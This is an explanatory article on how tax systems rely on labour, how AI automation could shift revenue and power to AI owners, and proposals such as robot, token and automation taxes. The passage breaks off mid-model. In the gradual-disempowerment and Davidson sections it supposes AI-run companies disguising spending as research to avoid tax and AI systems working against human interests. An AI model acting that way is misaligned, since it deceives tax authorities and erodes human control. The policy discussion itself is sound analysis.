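# Taxing People but Not AI Output: How Tax Design Could Shift Power to AI Owners, and the Alternatives Proposed

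## What governments tax now, and where AI fits

Governments in rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from wages and other personal income, and close to a third from what households buy. Taxes on company profits bring in much less. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a large part of the paid work that people now do, the income from that work will go to AI owners, meaning the people and companies that own the models, the chips they run on, or shares in either. Tax revenue could then shrink, and some writers add that governments would lose a reason to care what their citizens want. Economists, lawyers and AI companies have proposed remedies that range from a tax on robots to public stakes in AI companies, though some economists want no special tax. The existing tax system already collects some revenue from AI.

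### Where the money comes from

The standard comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. Its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts the average member's taxes at 34.1% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) in 2024, a provisional figure and the highest average on record. The UK collected 34.4% and the US 25.6%. The breakdown by type of tax runs to 2023 and covers all levels of government, so the American column includes state and city taxes.

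| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | OECD average | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 30.2 | 40.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | 20.5 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| Tax on company profits | 11.9 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Social security contributions, which Americans call payroll taxes, are charged on wages. Together with personal income tax, they make up 49% of revenue in both the average OECD country and the UK, and 64% in the US. The US share is high partly because the country has no VAT, a sales tax that firms collect in stages. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, notes that the US is the only OECD country without one; most states and many local governments tax retail sales instead.

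The US is also unusual in its taxes on company profits. Profit taxes in the average OECD country rose from 2.1% of GDP in 1965 to 3.8% in 2023. US federal receipts from profit taxes fell from 3.5% of GDP in fiscal 1962 to an estimated 1.2% in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*. Some of the gap exists because owners of partnerships and many other private American firms pay tax on the profits through their personal returns. An argument about the US federal budget may therefore not hold in Europe, and it fits poor countries even less well. Taxes in low-income countries were just 13% of GDP in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Low- and middle-income countries get over half of their tax revenue, on average, from goods and services.

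### How much of it comes from labour

One number turns up again and again in this debate: three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, give it, and a footnote shows how they got there. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal revenue and individual income tax about 49%. Only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, so they count the other four fifths as labour. That makes 36 + 39 = 75. (Anton Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

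Other writers give a higher number. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* has 84%, and a commentary in IPS Journal has roughly 85% from "taxing people and their work". To reach these figures one has to count the whole of the income tax, including what a shareholder pays on dividends. The federal accounts for fiscal 2025 reproduce both results. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) lists $1,748 billion of payroll tax and $2,656 billion of individual income tax in a total of $5,235 billion. Count all of the income tax and the share is 84%; count four fifths of it and the share is 74%. (The total has since grown a little, to $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, as Burns reported in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (2026).)

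The lower figure is the better one, though it is approximate because pensions and business income are hard to classify. Korinek and Lockwood's four fifths includes retirement income. A pension is arguably a delayed wage, but a pensioner does not lose it when an AI system takes over somebody's job. A self-employed dentist's business income, by contrast, is mostly pay for the dentist's own work. The OECD (2025) avoids some of this trouble by splitting personal income tax into employment, self-employment, capital, and pensions and benefits. Employment was the largest source in all 29 countries that supplied data, and in 15 of them it brought in between 60% and 80% of the tax. Capital brought in less than 5% in ten countries. The OECD is not consistent, however, as its overview page *Personal and property taxes* puts all personal income tax under "labour taxes".

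The classification matters because payroll tax applies only to wages, while income tax can also apply to income from capital. If a company replaces its staff with software and pays out the savings as dividends, the government loses the payroll tax but still collects some personal income tax, from different people and often at a lower rate. A similar shift is already visible. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from employment fell in 19 of 29 OECD countries, and the share from capital rose in 17 of those 19.

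The three-quarters figure also covers only federal taxes. American states and cities rely heavily on sales and property taxes. Applying Korinek and Lockwood's method to all levels of government lowers labour's share to about 55%, assuming that state income taxes have the same mix as the federal one.

### One AI service, from sale to profit

Suppose a company sells access to an AI assistant for £100 a year in an invented country with a 20% VAT and a 25% tax on profits.

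A household that subscribes pays £120, and £20 of that goes to the government. In the US, the same household would pay sales tax only in some states, because not all of them tax digital services.

An accountancy firm that subscribes also pays £120, but it claims back the £20 of VAT. It then deducts the remaining £100 from its taxable profit, which cuts its profit tax by £25. Firms get the same treatment for paper, electricity and legal advice. They can reclaim VAT because otherwise a product that passed through five firms would be taxed five times. The government collects its VAT when the accountants bill their household clients, whose fees cover the cost of the AI. Banks, insurers and hospitals usually can't reclaim the VAT they pay on an AI service, because they charge no VAT on most of what they sell. Since wages carry no VAT, the rule slightly favours human workers in those industries.

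The seller then spends £60 of its £100 on salaries, electricity and other running costs, and pays 25% tax on the remaining £40, or £10. Its shareholders pay tax again when they receive dividends or sell their shares at a gain. The company or its landlord also pays property tax on the data centre. Companies pay this tax on land and buildings and, in many American states, on machinery too. Transformer reports that the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider lists property tax among the taxes that only humans pay, which is wrong.

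The seller's tax bill changes if it spends its £40 of profit on new chips. Under ordinary rules, it would deduct their cost over the years it uses them. Many tax codes instead allow expensing, which means deducting the whole cost at once. The American version is 100% bonus depreciation. With expensing, the seller has no taxable profit and pays no profit tax that year.

### Three complaints about "untaxed" AI

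So AI output is already taxed in some form. People who call it untaxed usually have one of three complaints in mind, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

One complaint is that firms owe payroll tax on workers but not on AI. A firm that pays a clerk £40,000 might owe another £6,000 in payroll tax, and the clerk also pays income tax. A firm that pays £40,000 for an AI service that does the same job owes no payroll tax on it. The firm can deduct the £40,000 from its profit in both cases, so deductibility doesn't contribute to the gap. A government could close the gap equally well by taxing the AI or by cutting payroll tax and raising the money elsewhere.

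How far the gap pushes firms towards machines depends on the tax's incidence, meaning who ends up bearing it, which may not be whoever sends the money to the government. If employers respond to a £6,000 payroll tax by paying £4,500 less in wages, workers bear three quarters of it. If workers bear all of it, the clerk earns £6,000 less but costs the firm no more than without the tax, so the tax gives the firm no extra reason to automate.

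A broader complaint is that all capital, including AI, is taxed too lightly. The OECD's *The taxation of labour vs. capital income* finds that individuals generally pay less tax on dividends and capital gains than on wages, though the gap tends to narrow once the tax already paid by the company is included. Whether lighter taxation is a fault depends on which part of the profit it applies to. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere at similar risk, then £5 a year on a £100 investment is the normal return, just enough to justify investing. If the investment earns £12 because no competitor can copy it, the other £7 is economic rent. Taxing the £5 will drive some investors elsewhere, but they should still invest if only part of the £7 is taxed, because they would keep more than they could earn elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to get better at finding and taxing rents, and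 they name monopoly profits in AI and datasets that nobody can replicate as likely sources. They concede that rent is hard to distinguish from normal return in practice.

The remaining complaint is about reinvestment, and here the arithmetic is less obvious than it looks. Expensing seems to hand the company the whole tax, but mostly it postpones it. Say £100 of chips pays back £105 a year later. At a 25% rate the deduction saves the company £25 now, and next year the government takes a quarter of £105, which is £26.25. It has its £25 back with 5% interest and nothing more, so the normal return has escaped tax. Now let the chips pay back £112. The government takes £28, and the extra £1.75 is exactly a quarter of the £7 of rent. Expensing by itself, in other words, turns a profit tax into a tax on rent, which is roughly what many economists want. (This assumes that the company has other profits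 to set the deduction against.)

If the company spends the whole £112 on more chips, it deducts that too and owes nothing for another year. It can repeat this for as long as it keeps buying. The government is like a silent partner with a 25% stake in a business that never pays out. Its stake grows on paper but provides no money for public services such as hospitals. Korinek and Lockwood describe an extreme hypothetical case in which AI systems run AI companies by themselves, reinvest most of the surplus and generate little tax revenue of any kind.

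US tax receipts show that investment deductions can reduce revenue substantially. Federal revenue from corporate income tax fell by $78 billion, or 15%, in fiscal 2025. The Congressional Budget Office attributed this partly to a July 2025 law that let companies take larger deductions for certain investments, and partly to postponed deadlines that had pushed $35 billion of payments into the previous year. Over the first nine months of fiscal 2026, corporate receipts fell by another $86 billion, or 24%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Neither figure separates AI companies from the rest, so neither shows how much of the drop comes from spending on chips and data centres.

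### From robots to tokens

The idea of taxing robots that replace workers reached a wide public in February 2017, when Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the news site Quartz that a robot that takes over a factory worker's job should be taxed at a similar level. In the same month, the European Parliament called for EU-wide rules on robotics but rejected a robot tax to pay for retraining workers. Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, proposed a way to calculate such a tax, modelled on Switzerland's treatment of housing. Switzerland taxes homeowners on the rent their own homes could fetch, so that they have no tax advantage over tenants. Oberson would similarly tax robots on an imputed salary, an estimate of what the employer would have paid the workers they replaced. If a machine did the work of two clerks on £40,000 each, the employer would owe tax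 as if it paid £80,000 in wages. Oberson told Transformer that the reaction was "intense" and negative. In the same article, the economist Spencer Bastani raises the practical objection that somebody must decide which machines replace workers and which merely make them more productive. South Korea's policy, which some researchers call the first robot tax, avoided this problem by working through a tax credit for investment in automation instead of a charge on robots.

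Interest faded for some years and returned in 2025 with different targets. AI that answers customers or writes code has no physical machine to count, but its sellers already measure its use in tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. Anthropic floated a tax on tokens sold to end users and, for a future in which AI systems consume much of the economy's resources, a tax on their computing power and hardware. The commentary in IPS Journal proposed starting with energy, chips or computing time, and cited the 15% fee that the US charges on sales of certain AI chips to China as a working model. By July 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) described a debate that had moved from theory to lawmakers and AI executives, including a US Senate bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Oberson's imputed salary requires a guess about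 a worker who is no longer there, whereas a token tax requires only a count of tokens. But that count does not show whether the customer was a household or a firm, which for Korinek and Lockwood determines whether the charge is an ordinary consumption tax or a tax on production.

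## The argument that present taxes would shift power from citizens to AI owners

People who fear this shift make an economic argument and a political one. The economic argument is that governments tax wages when workers earn them and again when households spend them, while a company that keeps reinvesting its surplus in chips can pay little tax for years, so its owners hold a growing share of wealth. The political argument is that a government that depends on taxes from working citizens has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and would lose that reason if its revenue came from AI. The two need separate treatment because heavy taxes on AI might solve the economic problem but make the political one worse.

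### A company that reinvests everything

In this example, the invented country with a 20% VAT and a 25% tax on profits also taxes labour costs at 30% (payroll and income tax together) and dividends at 20%. Three companies each add £100 of value in a year, meaning that their sales before VAT exceed their ordinary purchases from suppliers by £100. The first pays £70 in wages and distributes what is left of its £30 profit after tax. The second runs on AI, employs nobody and spends the whole £100 on chips and generators. The third also runs on AI but pays out all its profit.

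| Tax collected (£) | Employs people, pays out its profit | AI-run, reinvests everything | AI-run, pays out everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on the value added | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| VAT refund on equipment | 0.00 | −20.00 | 0.00 |
| Tax on wages | 21.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tax on profit | 7.50 | 0.00 | 25.00 |
| Tax on dividends | 4.50 | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| Total | 53.00 | 0.00 | 60.00 |

The middle column shows the complaint most clearly. The company pays £20 of VAT on its equipment, claims it back, and deducts the £100 price from its profit. (The chip-maker owes tax on its own value added, and if it employs many engineers, the government collects a lot of tax there.) *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists tax among several burdens on human labour, including minimum wages and safety standards, and argues that companies have one more reason to automate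 because AI faces few equivalents.

In the right-hand column, however, an AI-run company that pays out its profit yields £60 in tax, more than the company with staff, so in this example the government loses revenue from reinvestment rather than from automation itself. But pension funds and foreign investors often pay little or no tax on dividends, and without that tax the £60 falls to £45.

Foreign ownership may be the larger source of lost tax revenue for most countries, since few have leading AI companies. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European public finances. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12% but shifts income towards capital, which governments there tax more lightly than labour. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, their income from it escapes the consumption tax, and also the tax on capital if countries tax investors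 where they live. Public finances then get worse even if the government keeps its services fixed.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes robots, which a country can tax where they are located, from AI, whose profits come from intellectual property that a parent company can book in any country it chooses. In one simulated economy with a 15% robot tax, AI profits equal to 13.1% of output left the country, foreigners owned 64% of the capital, and taxes on the capital sector raised only 1.5% of output. These figures depend on assumptions about how firms behave, so the direction of the results is more informative than the exact values.

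Taxes on wages will shrink if wages do, whatever companies do with their profits. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) restate the formula in *Position*, a paper that promotes research on token taxes. If α is capital's share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to tax, the ceiling is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). If ε is 0.5 and labour gets 60% of income, the ceiling is 46% of output, far more than any country now collects from taxes on labour alone. The ceiling falls to 9.5% if labour's share falls to 10%.

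### Who owns what after 20 years

Taxing savers more heavily than AI companies also shifts wealth toward the companies' owners over many years. Suppose savers have £100 in an account and an AI company has £100 of chips, bought out of its profit, and both earn 10% a year. The savers pay 30% tax on their interest every year, so their money grows at 7%. The company reinvests everything and pays no tax, so its capital grows at 10%. After 20 years the savers have £387 and the company has £673. The AI owners' share of the total has risen from 50% to 63%.

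Differences in returns could produce the same result, and more powerfully than tax. If AI owners and ordinary savers started with equal wealth and earned 15% and 5% a year, with no tax on either, the AI owners would have 86% of the combined wealth after 20 years. Equal tax treatment would therefore slow the concentration of wealth but wouldn't stop it if AI were far more profitable than everything else. Savers whose pension funds hold shares in the AI company are also part owners and would share in its gains.

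### When postponement becomes permanent

The usual reply to the reinvestment complaint is that expensing only postpones the tax, which is as true over 20 years as over one. If the company then stops reinvesting and sells its chips for £673, it owes 25% of that, or £168. The £25 that the government gave up at the start would have grown to the same amount at 10% a year. The owners keep £505, which is still more than the savers end up with, because the savers paid tax on the normal return every year and the owners did not. A government could reduce that gap by taxing ordinary savings less.

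The government can collect tax even if the company never completely stops reinvesting. Suppose £100 of chips earns £10 a year after the company has replaced the ones that wear out. If the company pays out all £10, before tax, the government collects £2.50 a year for ever. If it reinvests £9 of every £10 and pays out the rest, the government collects only 25p in the first year. But the company and its tax bill then grow by 9% a year, and the bill passes £2.50 after 27 years.

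At a discount rate of 10%, both streams of tax are worth £25 today. In general, a company with capital K that earns a return r and grows at a rate g pays τ(r − g)K in tax each year, where τ is the tax rate. If r is also the discount rate, that stream is worth τK for any g below r. When g equals r, the company reinvests its entire return and never pays any tax.

Ordinary companies don't reach that point, because they run out of profitable investments or their shareholders want the money. A government can also borrow against revenue it expects later, if lenders expect it too. The reply is therefore a good one for a company going through a few years of heavy building.

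It is weaker where something could reduce or eliminate the postponed tax before it falls due. A later government might cut the rate, and a rate of 15% would reduce the £168 to £101. The company might move its most valuable intellectual property to a low-tax country, as Irwin and colleagues say multinationals already do. Shareholders who need cash can borrow against their shares instead of taking dividends, and in the US their heirs then owe no income tax on the gain made before the owner's death. In the extreme case, which Korinek and Lockwood imagine, AI systems run the company and nobody ever takes the money out.

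### Why states have needed their citizens

The political mechanism would operate even if the government's finances were sound. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, which could happen without a machine uprising or a conspiracy. They think governments serve people tolerably well partly because of elections and partly because governments have depended on ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight wars.

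Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has to maintain whatever makes them productive, such as schools, courts and some freedom to invent things. If AI systems come to do most of the work and inventing, they will also generate most of the tax revenue. The government then gains less from an educated population and more from another data centre. It also risks less by rolling back civil liberties, because it loses little revenue if citizens stop working or paying taxes in protest. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as an existing example, though the record of oil states is mixed.

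One of the co-authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, put it more bluntly in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He gave the example of eighteenth-century Prussia, where, in an account he credits to the researcher Allan Dafoe, the elite reluctantly started educating ordinary people because armies with muskets needed them. If competition between states forced rulers to give their people more power, it could also reward rulers for taking that power back.

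Tax is one of three ties between a government and its citizens that the paper examines. The others are the police and army, whose members can refuse orders, and the legal system, in which people write and apply the rules. A government with an automated army could ignore its citizens even under a perfect tax system.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from incentives. They argue that states and large organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that can do nearly every job would remove the first reason and weaken the second. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

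They expect the AI version to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and its army. Neither limit would apply to advanced AI with robots.

Drago and Laine use schools as an example. They accept that parents will go on wanting human teachers, as people who doubt that AI will take every job often point out, but they ask who will pay for the schools when the pupils will never earn a taxable wage.

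According to *The Intelligence Curse*, the curse is taking hold when other countries' accounts start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, whereas taxes on company profits supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. That share is worth watching, but it is an unreliable warning sign, because Norway governs itself very well despite its oil revenue. Drago and Laine attribute this to its having been a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. A rising share would mean that a government could neglect its citizens and still fund itself, but whether it did so would depend on many other things.

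The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between paying tax and having political influence is crucial. He recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the "47%", the Americans who paid no federal income tax when Romney ran for president in 2012 but could still vote. Mowshowitz adds that ordinary people have little effective influence even now.

The example is not decisive, since many of those Americans paid payroll tax and did work that the country needed. Pensioners are a better example, because most of them have stopped working and politicians still seek their votes. But pensioners live among a working majority that expects to grow old, and there has not yet been a democracy in which nearly everyone was retired.

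### Less important, or actually poor

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, humans stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is wealthy by economic measures.

Suppose an economy grows from £100 to £1,000 while the share that people receive and spend as they choose falls from 100% to 20%. People now have £200, twice as much as before, but they are disempowered in relative terms because they direct only a fifth of economic activity. Now suppose that AI companies, bidding for the same land and electricity, triple the price of housing, food and heating. If people spend everything on those, their £200 buys what £67 used to buy, so they are worse off in absolute terms too.

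The savers who turned £100 into £387 suffered only a relative loss. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it serious, because people would no longer be able to steer the economy towards what they want. They also think prosperity could hide the change. Many people would accept that loss in return for the gain, though, and it isn't obvious that a government should stop them. In politics, a relative loss would leave a country with efficient services and regular elections, but voters' choices would no longer make much difference. If the loss were absolute, the state would treat its people as a nuisance to manage.

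Tax policy can address absolute poverty much more effectively than lost influence. A government with enough revenue can pay for everybody's heating, but it cannot so easily make itself depend on its citizens.

### The dilemma of living on AI revenue

This leaves governments with no comfortable choice. If they tax AI lightly, its owners grow richer relative to everyone else and can spend some of that money on lobbying to keep the taxes low. Heavy taxes would fund pensions and hospitals but make governments dependent on AI for revenue.

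Kulveit and colleagues call the second danger a shifted burden. Redistribution replaces lost wages only as long as the government remains willing to support people, and those who live on its payments have fewer ways to keep it willing. Citizens will have lost their economic influence over the state, and, as Kulveit and colleagues put it, "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans."

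Duvenaud also expects politics to turn nastier. Today, one person's business success usually doesn't make a neighbour worse off. If everybody lived on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to every person, people could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger payment to their own group. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments might then restrict protest to keep functioning.

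Taxing AI lightly is the worse side of the dilemma, however. Once AI does most of the work, a light tax on it will not make the government need its citizens again, and will leave the government with less money and more reason to please AI owners. Taxing what people spend doesn't restore that need either if they are spending government payments, because the government is collecting its own money back. The government will need its citizens' taxes only if they have income that it did not give them and cannot easily withdraw.

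Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on the revenue that AI generates, partly to give people money and partly to subsidise human participation in important fields. They also propose limiting AI's ownership of assets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people better ways to exercise influence, such as AI delegates that represent a person's interests. They would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

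They expect the tax and the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more such measures cost, the harder companies will try to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not. Drago and Laine likewise worry that a country that funds a UBI by taxing AI companies could fall behind. Their own programme focuses less on tax than on defences against AI catastrophes, AI that ordinary people own and control, and stronger democratic institutions.

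Irwin and colleagues handle the dilemma by acting early. They repeat the comparison with oil states and conclude that legislatures must pass a token tax before governments lose all incentive to do so. (They also write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong.)

Introducing the tax early addresses the risk that a government which no longer needs its citizens may not tax AI on their behalf. But if the tax works, the government will depend on AI revenue, and the paper doesn't explain why such a government would behave better than one that depends on oil. The design may help a little, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final use and exempt business customers, so the government would keep some interest in households being able to afford AI services.

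To answer the objection that the tax would discourage innovation, the paper suggests phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels, which is in tension with acting early. A legislature could do both by passing the law now with a trigger for later. But by the time the tax took effect, the companies that owed it would have far more money to spend on getting the law repealed.

### Davidson's doubts

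Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, thinks tax is a better remedy than this debate suggests. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which Davidson admits is a set of rough notes, he considers where income would go if people stopped earning wages. If AI systems earn nothing, it all goes to human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, Davidson writes, humans can easily tax the income at over 50% and share it out.

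Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people, and finds it hard to see how everybody, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, could lose control unless the AI systems themselves worked against human interests. This is a serious objection to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but Davidson acknowledges that most citizens would lose theirs either way.

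Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. But delaying a new tax makes it harder to enact, because the people who would pay it grow richer and more influential in the meantime.

Jan Kulveit answered in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that taxes and property rights both depend on the state to enforce them, so Davidson's remedy makes the state "a more load-bearing component of the system". Davidson asked why the state would be more load-bearing than it is today. Another commenter replied that people who lose their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might.

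Kulveit also doubted that income collected in people's names would remain under their control. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today the king has neither power. A different commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully, since Parliament fought one of them and beheaded him.

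A commenter in the same thread questioned whether governments could collect Davidson's 50%. The commenter suggested that taxing machines' income could be as hard as taxing corporate income, because AI systems could form legal organisations that blur the line between consumption and investment.

That line matters a great deal to a tax authority. Suppose an AI-run company spends £40 of its £100 surplus on computing time for a project that serves no customer or shareholder. It records the £40 as research, so it deducts the cost and reclaims the VAT. An owner who wanted to spend £40 on a hobby would have to take the money out of the company, pay tax on it, and then pay VAT on the purchase. Tax inspectors already deal with a mild form of this problem when a director charges a yacht to the company, but they can recognise a yacht as a personal expense. There may be no obvious way to classify the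 AI company's £40. The company would have used up the money without ever paying it out, so the tax on a payout would be lost rather than delayed.

Davidson called this a distinctive way to shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer, and agreed that it would avoid tax. Davidson still thought taxation was a good response to any wages that AI systems earn.

The notes also include a proposal to free people from dependence on the state. The government would use AI taxes to give everybody some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income of their own that the government would not have to renew each year. The government could still seize the capital, but that would mean taking property from every voter, which is harder than cutting a payment in the annual budget.

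The sums would have to be large. A government that put £1,000 a year into each person's account for 20 years, at a 5% return, would leave everyone with about £33,000, enough to pay £1,650 a year. An income of £20,000 a year would require £400,000 per person at the same return.

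## The case for taxing automation

Most economists who have modelled a tax on automation want it to change what firms do, though it would also raise money. Their three arguments are that the tax could raise the wages of people whose work machines do, stop firms from cutting so many jobs that they run short of customers, and push inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. These arguments lead to very different tax rates, and some stop applying as automation advances.

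### Raising the wages of displaced workers

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) build the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* around the fact that tax authorities see only what people earn, not how many hours they worked or what they could have earned. If a government could identify everyone who had lost out to robots, it wouldn't need to tax robots, because it could let firms automate freely, tax the winners and send the losers money.

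In one model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. Suppose a machine operator works 2,000 hours a year at £12.50 an hour, earning £25,000, while an engineer earns £50 an hour. If the government tops up the income of everyone on £25,000, an engineer can qualify by working only 500 hours. The more generous the top-up, the more engineers will do this, so the government has to limit it.

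A tax on robots eases the problem. Firms buy fewer robots, so they want more operators and fewer engineers. Say the wages move to £13 and £48. An engineer now has to work 542 hours to match an operator's £26,000, so cutting hours is less tempting and the government can afford a larger top-up. The price is lost output, because firms use people for some jobs that robots would do more cheaply. (Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, object to taxes on productive machinery for this reason, which economists know as the principle of production efficiency.)

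Using figures for the US economy, Rebelo and colleagues put the best tax on robot purchases at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third, and zero after that. They estimate that the US tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform.

The robot tax rate falls because workers in the model choose an occupation before their first job and cannot change it later. The government can therefore support a 50-year-old machine operator without encouraging anyone to become one. If it promised the same support to future operators, young people would have less reason to train for other work. So the tax helps only the generations that had already chosen their occupations, and it ends when they retire.

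Rebelo and colleagues acknowledge that a government would find it hard to stick to this plan. By 2048 a new group of middle-aged operators will be unable to retrain, and the government would gain by taxing robots to help them. The zero rate is best only if the government can commit to it decades ahead.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning get a similar rate, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Slashdot's *A Modest Robot Levy Could Help Combat Effects of Automation*. They make fewer assumptions about the structure of the economy and rely more on measurements of how robots have changed wages. They also expect the best rate to fall once robots are common, because one more robot then adds little to inequality.

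Uwe Thuemmel's model has a third group of workers, who do manual jobs that robots can't do, such as cleaning. Many of them earn less than the routine workers whom a robot tax protects, and they may gain from robots, so the tax can hurt low earners. Thuemmel finds that the best policy could in principle be a subsidy for robots, but for the US it is a small tax that becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

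Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero, because in the long run the harm from lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. In their main simulation, it is better to cut taxes on low-skilled wages and, above all, on consumption. This is closer to the result of Rebelo and colleagues than it looks, since their tax also ends at zero. Rebelo and colleagues want the tax during the decades in which older workers are stuck, which a long-run comparison leaves out.

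This argument does little to address worries about AI owners. In the model of Rebelo and colleagues, competitive firms sell robots at cost and the robots wear out within a decade, so nobody grows rich by owning them. The tax instead narrows the gap between two groups of workers. Automation also raises total tax revenue in the model, so the tax is not needed to replace lost revenue, which was Bill Gates's reason for proposing a robot tax in 2017.

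The falling rate also depends on young people being able to train for work that AI can't do. If AI can do both the operator's job and the engineer's, training no longer protects them, and the argument for ending the tax on schedule is weaker. But this doesn't mean the tax should be permanent. In an earlier version of their paper, Rebelo and colleagues found that robots were worth taxing only while automation was partial, because once machines do all the routine work, there are no routine workers whose wages the tax could raise.

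### When AI replaces office work

AI replaces different workers than factory robots do, which can reverse the tax advice. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers, while ordinary machinery does the opposite.

Suppose an office worker earns £30 an hour and a plumber £20. If AI changes their pay to £26 and £21, the gap narrows. The office worker then has less to gain from cutting hours to qualify for a plumber's tax treatment, so the government can redistribute more easily. The best policy at this stage is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery. If AI then changes their pay to £18 and £23, plumbers now earn more, and more AI widens the gap. The government should now tax AI and subsidise ordinary machinery and manual work. A universal basic income would not change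 either conclusion.

Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and they think it could come soon. Workers in the model can't actually switch, but its advice reverses roughly when manual work starts to pay better than cognitive work. Governments could watch for this in the statistics they already collect on pay by occupation. The result gives the direction of the tax but not the rate. It also leaves out ownership, so an office worker's pay cut counts as progress towards equality even if in reality the money goes to an AI company's shareholders. A government that cared about this would have reason to tax AI, or at least the profits from it, before manual workers' pay overtook that of cognitive workers.

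Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, use a task-based theory, which treats production as a set of tasks that firms can assign to people or machines, to show that automation calls for more progressive taxation of labour income, according to the summary in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. A steeper tax on labour income has a practical advantage over a robot tax, because it doesn't require a definition of a robot. But it can raise little revenue once wages are a small part of income.

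### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make a case for taxing automation that would hold even if the government cared only about profits. A firm that replaces a clerk with AI saves part of the clerk's wage. The clerk then spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on the firm's competitors. The firm therefore weighs the whole saving against only its own small share of the lost sales. Its competitors do the same, and together they cut more jobs than is good for their own profits.

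The model has N identical firms in one industry, and each firm automates a share α of its tasks. The other symbols are:

- w is the wage for a task and c is the cost of having AI do it, so s = w − c is the saving from automating it.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. The industry then loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales for every task that firms automate.
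- k measures how quickly tasks become harder to hand over to AI.

A firm automates until the savings from the last task equal its costs. Automating that task saves the firm s, costs kα to integrate, where α is the automation rate, and loses the firm ℓ/N in sales, which is its share of the loss ℓ across all N firms. Setting s − ℓ/N − kα to zero gives an automation rate of (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would count all of ℓ and choose the lower rate (s − ℓ)/k. A Pigouvian tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task leads each firm to choose that lower rate, because it charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose.

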